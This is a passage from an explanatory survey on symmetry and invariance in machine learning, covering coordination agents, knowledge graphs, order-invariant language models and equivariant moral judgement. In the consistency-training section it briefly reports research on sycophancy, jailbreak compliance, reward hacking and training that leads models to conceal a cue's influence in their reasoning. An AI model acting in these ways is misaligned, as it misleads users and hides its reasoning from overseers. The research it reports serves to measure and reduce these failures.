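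Muglich and colleagues note that equivariance alone cannot ensure coordination, since an agent that acts at random is also equivariant. Averaging can make an agent act more randomly if it behaves very differently under different colourings, which may be why SAD improved so little.

#### Conventions that no relabelling removes

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) identifies a flaw in Other-Play, using a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain 1 point if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. They see each other's first choice before the second round.

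The first round is a guess worth 0 on average. If the players match, which happens half the time, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and either plan earns 1. Otherwise, they guess again. Both plans are therefore worth 1/2 and are optimal under Other-Play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail after an initial match, and the expected reward is −1/2. Permuting the levers does not help the players choose the same plan, because it leaves both plans unchanged.

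Hanabi agents can have the same problem. Hu and colleagues found an Other-Play agent that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so colour symmetry does not exclude it, but a new partner would not guess it. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that incompatible conventions like this, rather than poor training, may explain the gap of more than 8 points between Other-Play's self-play and cross-play scores.

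They prove that a shared tie-breaking rule solves the problem as Hu and colleagues framed it. But a rule that developers agree on in advance is itself an arbitrary convention, which the method was meant to avoid. They therefore propose a stricter test, in which developers may share general ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines the related question of how robust these methods are to implementation details.

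*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns transformations that preserve a strategy's expected reward, even if they are not symmetries of the game's rules. Using them improved coordination significantly, but the result depends heavily on the strategies the method learns them from. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) gives agents a signal based on what both are attending to, which can help even when the game has no symmetry.

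Labels can also make coordination easier. Two people told to pick a number from one to ten may both pick seven. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) removes this help in a test of language models by numbering the levers differently for each player. The numbering stays fixed over several rounds, so the players can still build a convention from what happens in the game.

#### People as partners

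Human partners differ from an agent by more than a relabelling. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play with one self-play agent and one Other-Play agent, both chosen for their cross-play scores. The players averaged 9.15 points with the self-play agent and 15.75 with the Other-Play agent, which did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents trained separately with only the random seed changed, so success with other AI agents was a poor predictor of success with people.

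Later work supports that caution. According to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), self-play and cross-play scores only weakly to moderately predict which Hanabi agents people prefer. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues call coordination with humans a significant open challenge. They provide test partners trained on records of human games. These partners can reflect conventions that can't be worked out from the symmetries of the rules.

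### When the patterns themselves change

For transfer between graphs to succeed, the same pattern of connections must support the same conclusion in both. Suppose a third graph contains the facts (Ann, supports, United), (United, plays in, Oslo), (Ann, was born in, Oslo), (Ben, supports, Rovers) and (Rovers, plays in, Rome). It is a renamed copy of the office graph, so an equivariant model answers the query (Ben, was born in, ?) with Rome and gives it the same score as the corresponding answer in the office graph. But where people were born depends much less on their team than where they live depends on their employer, so Rome may be wrong even though the facts in the two graphs match after renaming.

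Training data can cause the same problem. Zhou and colleagues divided facts from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, by topic and tested models on four topics absent from training. After training on infrastructure and science, ULTRA ranked the correct relation first 80.1% of the time. Replacing science with locations lowered this to 48.7%. Adding sport to infrastructure and science gave 79.3%, but adding locations instead gave 22.4%. ULTRA ignores the names in all these graphs, so unfamiliar words cannot be the reason for the drops.

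Zhou and colleagues suspect that the location graph contains patterns that conflict with those in the other graphs. How much harm this does depends on the model. ISDEA+, another doubly equivariant network, scored 85.2% after training on locations alone, compared with 80.7% after training on infrastructure alone. No model improved consistently as the number of training topics grew. Zhou and colleagues conclude that double equivariance is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of transfer.

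A developer could also give the model the names as input, so that it can distinguish "was born in" from "lives in". Some link predictors do this by passing descriptions of entities and relations through a language model. Renaming is then no longer an exact symmetry, and Galkin and colleagues expect that a model trained on general English would be unlikely to transfer to graphs with descriptions in another language or in specialist terms.

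## Language models and moral rules, where symmetries are inexact

Ilievski and colleagues wanted guarantees for foundation models, which include language models, but text has few exact symmetries. Swapping two words usually changes the meaning of a sentence, and no formula generates all the sentences that mean the same as a given one. The clearest exception is the order of options in a multiple-choice question.

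### The order of answer options

Suppose a question asks for the capital of France and offers Budapest, Paris and Zurich. The answer is Paris in all six orders, but language models often change their answers when someone reorders the options. Models that judge which of two texts is better may likewise favour whichever comes first.

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) modifies existing language models so that the order of the options cannot affect the answer. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers register the order of tokens only through position codes, which number the tokens, and a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier ones. *Set-LLM* replaces both, because the model could reconstruct the order from the mask alone.

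The new position codes start every option at the same number. Suppose the question occupies positions 0 to 5 and the model splits Budapest into "Buda" and "pest". Then "Buda", "Paris" and "Zurich" all have position 6, and "pest" has position 7. The text after the options starts at position 10, because the options contain four tokens in total, whatever their order.

The new mask lets tokens in the prompt attend forwards as well as backwards, but tokens in one option cannot attend to those in another. Without this restriction, the model could not distinguish the statements "Paris is great" and "London is awful" from "Paris is awful" and "London is great", since both pairs have the same words at the same positions. With the restriction, "great" can attend to "Paris" but not "London" in the first pair, and the reverse in the second.

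The proof of invariance takes one line. Let X be the matrix of token features, A the attention weights and W the layer's value weights. Reordering the options multiplies X by a permutation matrix P and changes A to PAPᵀ, so the layer's output becomes

PAPᵀPXW = PAXW,

which is the original output in the new order. The tokens after the options do not move, so the model's answer stays the same.

The table shows results for Gemma 2B, a small Google model, after fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of mostly four-option questions. The last column counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in every order of the options.

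| Version | Average over all orders | Correct in every order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| Ordinary, extra training | 56.3% | 26.9% |
| Ordinary, extra training, majority vote over all orders | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| No information about word order | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| New position codes, no restriction between options | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Set-LLM | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Set-LLM, extra training | 65.0% | 65.0% |

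The version with no information about word order is also exactly invariant, but it ignores the order of words within sentences as well, and its accuracy is much lower. Here too, a symmetry group that is too large for the task reduces accuracy. The extra training on about 10,000 general instructions helped Set-LLM much more than the ordinary model, so the 65.0% does not come from invariance alone.

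The guarantee holds only if the user removes labels such as A, B and C, which would put the order back into the text, and runs the model at 32-bit precision to keep rounding errors from changing answers. The correct answer must also not depend on the order, as it does with an option such as "none of the above". *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) therefore tests only reorderings that leave the expected answer unchanged.

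An alternative is canonicalisation, which puts the options in a standard order. A program can do this by sorting them alphabetically before the model sees them. Asking the model itself to restore a standard order is less promising. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer made only of attention layers cannot learn to do this, even when its input describes the permutation.

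For Set-LLM, the orbit of a question consists of its reorderings, so the guarantee does not extend to new questions. Egressy and Stühmer tested transfer to new questions by fine-tuning on one benchmark and evaluating on three others. Set-LLM did best in 10 of 12 cases, which is encouraging but does not follow from the proof.

### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Most irrelevant features of a prompt cannot be listed, unlike the possible orders of four options. A user may mention a mistaken opinion and the model may agree with it, which is called sycophancy. Someone may also put a harmful request inside a story so that the model complies, which is called a jailbreak. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treat both as failures of invariance in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, and try to train the invariance into the model.

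Their training data consist of pairs of prompts, a clean one and a wrapped one that adds the irrelevant cue. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers the clean prompt, and training then teaches it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead matches the model's internal activations h, by minimising

the average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

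over all layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. Here h₀ comes from a frozen copy of the original model. Neither method needs anyone to write model answers.

The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The harmless requests in the last row resemble harmful ones.

| Measure | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists the user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
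| Accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Complies with jailbreaks (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Answers harmless requests (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

BCT nearly eliminated compliance with one set of jailbreaks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. It had apparently learned to ignore differences that should have changed its response. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce these refusals. The effect on sycophancy was small because this model was already fairly resistant. In Gemma 3 27B, BCT raised resistance from 67.8% to 79.5%, and ACT raised it to 80.1%.

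Consistency training also assumes that the model responds well to the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak examples for which this was true. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails, using models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. ACT reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in the scoring of its work, by 55 percentage points on average, but it increased sycophancy by 19 points. The sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers to clean prompts too, so training extended this behavior to other prompts.

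#### Which part of the response should stay the same

BCT matches the entire response, which can hide a cue's influence. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, looked at cases where a cue still changed the model's answer after training. BCT had made the model less likely to mention the cue in these cases, so the cue's influence would have been harder for a person to notice when reading the model's reasoning.

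Their alternative matches only how often the model chooses the answer that the cue suggests. If p is this rate with the cue and p₀ the rate without it, each response to the prompt with the cue earns the reward

−(p − p₀)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the response follows the cue and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.40 and p₀ = 0.05, following the cue earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and not following it earns +0.14. The reward ignores everything else in the response. In two open models, this reduced the influence of new kinds of cue at least as much as BCT did, and the models largely continued to mention the cues. It required far more computation per training example.

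### A proposal for moral rules

A more ambitious proposal, which appeared on the web forum LessWrong, is to make a model's moral judgements equivariant. Suppose someone asks what to do about a colleague, Ahmed, who is embezzling money. Replacing Ahmed with Colin should change the name in the advice and nothing else. If s swaps the two names and f is the model, then

f(sx) = s f(x).

In the proposal's terms, judging the case and swapping the names should commute, meaning their order should not matter. If the advice is simply "report this person to the police", the requirement reduces to invariance.

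The author hopes that equivariance will reduce the amount of data a language model needs, as it does in image recognition. A model that has learned that it was wrong of Alice to kill someone and then eat a sandwich shouldn't need another training example in which she eats a burrito. The author also wants a guarantee that the model follows a given principle, and doubts that training on human ratings can provide one at scale. But the author calls the idea speculative, admits that it is not obvious how to make a network equivariant to a moral or legal principle, and suggests starting with a toy language model that produces two-word sentences.

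One commenter replied that physicists already use equivariant transformers and that symmetry often makes networks considerably more capable. Another had built networks for several unusual symmetry groups and offered to design one for any specific group. The step still missing is to express the moral principle as a group of transformations, and both replies help only someone who has already done that.

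*Alignment from equivariance II*, by the same author, answers the objection that moral rules concern meaning, whereas a small change of wording can greatly change a language model's internal representation. It suggests asking the model a yes-or-no moral question in English, having it translate the question into German, and asking it again in German. If the answers agree over a set of questions, they may reveal what the model means independently of the wording. This is a useful test of consistency, but a model that always answered "no" and "nein" would pass it. A commenter also doubted that anyone could define suitable quantities to measure inside the model.

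CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* aims to guarantee how a system acts rather than how it judges. It proposes developing architectures that provably act on preferences chosen by the designer, whatever the system learns. This too was an unfunded research proposal at the time. The institute notes that an agent acts on its own model of the world, so the guarantee is only as good as that model. An agent that always tried to prevent gas leaks would still do nothing about a leak it failed to recognise.

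### Testing the idea against the guarantee

The orbit-error theorem sets conditions on the true function, the model, the loss and the new input, all of which require a group.

Paraphrasing is not a group action because it is not reversible. "The doctor who treats Ann was late" and "Ann's physician was late" can both become "Ann's doctor was late", and there is no way to tell from the new sentence which one it came from. A mathematician could still construct a group by sorting all sentences into classes with the same meaning and taking every permutation of the sentences within each class, but would first have to know which sentences mean the same, which is the difficult part of the task.

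#### Relevance depends on context

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, altered 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Surface edits, such as changing the weather or the time of day, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts of four language models. That is within the range of 4% to 13% at which the models disagreed with themselves when asked the same question again. Changing the point of view, for example from first to third person, flipped 24.3%.

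Two reviewers checked a sample of 100 and found that these edits preserved the central conflict. But no type of edit is irrelevant in every story. The time of day doesn't matter if someone forgot a birthday, but it does if a neighbour was playing the drums. Names can matter too. The LessWrong proposal concedes that the right follow-up questions might differ if a stranger assaults Ahmed rather than Colin, perhaps because of a possible racial motive. A designer who imposed invariance to names or times in every story would be left with at least the minimum error that an incorrect symmetry causes.

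#### Small changes add up

Each sentence below is close to a rewording of the one before it.

1. Ann borrowed Ben's ladder and didn't mention it.
2. Ann borrowed Ben's ladder without asking.
3. Ann took Ben's ladder without asking.
4. Ann took Ben's ladder without his permission.
5. Ann stole Ben's ladder.

If a model f must be exactly invariant to each rewording, then f(x₁) = f(x₂) = f(x₃) = f(x₄) = f(x₅), so it must score borrowing and theft as equally wrong. If the right scores for wrongness are 0.1 for the first sentence and 0.9 for the last, a single score for both must be off by at least 0.4 for one of them. The same problem arises with the 10-degree rotations that eventually turn a 6 into a 9.

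A tolerance only partly solves the problem. If each rewording may change the score by at most ε, four steps can change it by at most 4ε. With ε = 0.05, the first and last scores differ by at most 0.2 when they should differ by 0.8, so at least one of them is off by 0.3 or more. Getting both right requires ε to be at least 0.2. A model that gives only yes-or-no verdicts can get both right only by changing its verdict abruptly somewhere in the chain.

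*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) uses a different requirement for cases that change by degrees. As one morally relevant quantity increases, a model's verdict may change, but it should move in only one direction. In one scenario, a support agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest of five prices and 2% of the time at the highest. The requirement allows this sensible change, which invariance would rule out.

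#### Models, judges and disagreement

Current models are also far from invariant to paraphrase. Libert and colleagues tested nine of them on three dilemmas, with five paraphrases of each version. In the worst case, the share of runs in which a model took a given action differed by 99 percentage points between paraphrases. Stability alone wasn't enough either, because a stable model can fail to respond when relevant facts change. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet kept answering a customer's question even after being told that the company's documents contained errors and that the customer would rather read the policy online.

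The loss raises a further difficulty because the judge may not respect the symmetry. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small language model to argue about moral dilemmas, with the model itself judging which of two arguments was better. The model often changed its preference when the arguments were swapped, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and counted a reversal as a tie, which removes the effect of order from the reward.

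Training reduced the share of ambiguous dilemmas in which reordering the options flipped the model's verdict, from 14.3% to 6.6%. But the model's sycophancy hardly changed, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. As the theorem would predict, giving the same verdict in both orders didn't make the verdict right.

People disagree about the true function for many moral questions. Suppose someone can rescue only one of two drowning people. An impartial person might treat swapping "your brother" with "a stranger" as irrelevant, while someone who values family ties would not. Building in invariance to this swap would settle the dispute for every user. *Alignment from equivariance II* accepts that what counts as an irrelevant detail is subjective and leaves the choice to the people in charge.

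*Moral gauge theory*, another online proposal, looks for quantities that stay the same when the moral framework changes, much as physical quantities do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Its author does not know which symmetries would be right or how to implement them. Unlike coordinate systems, which describe the same facts, moral frameworks can give opposite verdicts, and then a verdict that is the same under both can match at most one of them.

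### Constraints beyond groups

Supporters of built-in structure can reply that constraints on a network do not have to come from groups. *Position* (2024), a paper by researchers at Symbolica, Google DeepMind and two British universities, proposes categorical deep learning, which uses category theory, the mathematics of how operations combine. Dudzik, Veličković and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Species*, reproduce its argument that geometric deep learning can represent only symmetries, whereas many useful operations are not symmetries. If a changes the input and b the output, the more general condition is

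f(a(x)) = b(f(x)),

with no requirement that a or b be reversible.

Summing a list is a simple example. The sum of 5, 2 and 4 is 5 plus the sum of 2 and 4, so f(first item, rest) = first item + f(rest). This equation relates a list to a shorter one rather than to a transformed copy of itself. Together with the sum of the empty list, it determines the sum of a list of any length. A recurrent network has the same structure but learns how to combine each item with the result so far. According to CyberCat Institute, designers could build the grammar of a programming language into a network in a similar way.

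A legal rule might also suit this approach. If borrowing is permitted only when the owner consents and nobody is harmed, an architecture could compute the verdict from separate judgements about consent and harm. It would then always combine the two judgements correctly, though either judgement could still be wrong.

This extension doesn't require transformations to be reversible, but the chaining problem remains. If each of several edits leaves f's output unchanged, so does applying them all in sequence, even if the edits can't be undone. Designers also still have to decide which edits are irrelevant.

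There are technical obstacles too. Dudzik and colleagues point out that ordinary programs can store pairs and triples of items in little memory, but the corresponding tensor products in a neural network grow much faster. With vectors of 100 numbers, a pair takes 10,000 numbers and a triple takes 1,000,000. They also say that nobody seems to have a good purely algebraic theory of attention, the central operation in language models.

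Narrow guarantees are already possible, however. Suppose a bank uses a language model to estimate the probability p(x) that an applicant will repay a loan, and wants to rule out any effect of whether the name is Ahmed or Colin. A program can exchange the two names throughout the application and average the results:

p̄(x) = (p(x) + p(sx)) / 2.

If the model gives 0.9 for one name and 0.6 for the other, averaging gives both versions 0.75. Swapping the names twice restores the original text, so this is group averaging over a group of two, and the invariance is exact without retraining the model. It works because a program can perform the swap without interpreting the text, repeated swaps never lead to a different case, and most people would agree that the name should not matter here. The guarantee does not cover an applicant's address or first language, which might still reveal what the name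 no longer does. The averaged score of 0.75 may also be a poor estimate for both applicants.
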